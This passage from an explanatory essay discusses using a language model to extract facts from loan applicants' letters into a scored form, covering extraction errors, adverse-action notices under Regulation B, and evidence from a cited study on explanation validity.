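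The lender now knows which factors it scored and exactly how much each one contributed. The applicant's tone and spelling can affect the points only by changing how the model fills in the form.

The points table can't explain a mistake on the form. Suppose the model counts "the missed payments" in the last sentence as two more. The form then shows four, the total rises to 5 and the lender refuses the loan. Its notice lists "missed payments; length of employment". That accurately describes the factors the system scored, and the applicant, who did miss two payments, sees nothing wrong with it.

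The remedy takes little effort. If the notice listed "missed payments: 4", the applicant would spot the error at once. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to state the value, but the comments don't prohibit it. The lender could also make the model quote the passage that supports each entry, which would reveal that it had counted the same payments twice. Anyone can check an entry like this against the letter in seconds, unlike a token's score, which nobody can verify by eye.

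Arunkumar's study offers some evidence on extraction errors, because it used a language model to list the facts that each explanation cited. In 2% to 8% of explanations in one condition, the model missed a fact that the text named word for word. Arunkumar's hand labels for a sample of 200 explanations gave the same verdict as the model's 95% of the time. The explanations were short texts about known rules, and applicants' letters may well be harder. Small error rates also add up. If a model fills in each of seven fields correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, about 13% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

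The same study supports computing the reasons from the rules before writing the explanation. When Arunkumar gave three of the smaller models a complete list of the reasons for each denial, their explanations were valid 95% of the time on average, far more often than when they had to find the reasons themselves. A fixed template that printed the list would presumably give valid explanations even more often.

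There is little published evidence on the whole design in lending, so it is unclear how much accuracy a lender would give up. The form can record only what its designers thought to ask. This one has no field for the cut in hours, so the applicant's explanation for the missed payments cannot affect the score. The lender could try to fix this with a broader field, such as "how responsible does the applicant seem, from 1 to 10?" The points table would still add up exactly, but the notice would have to cite "responsibility", and the lender would again need a language model to explain the rating.
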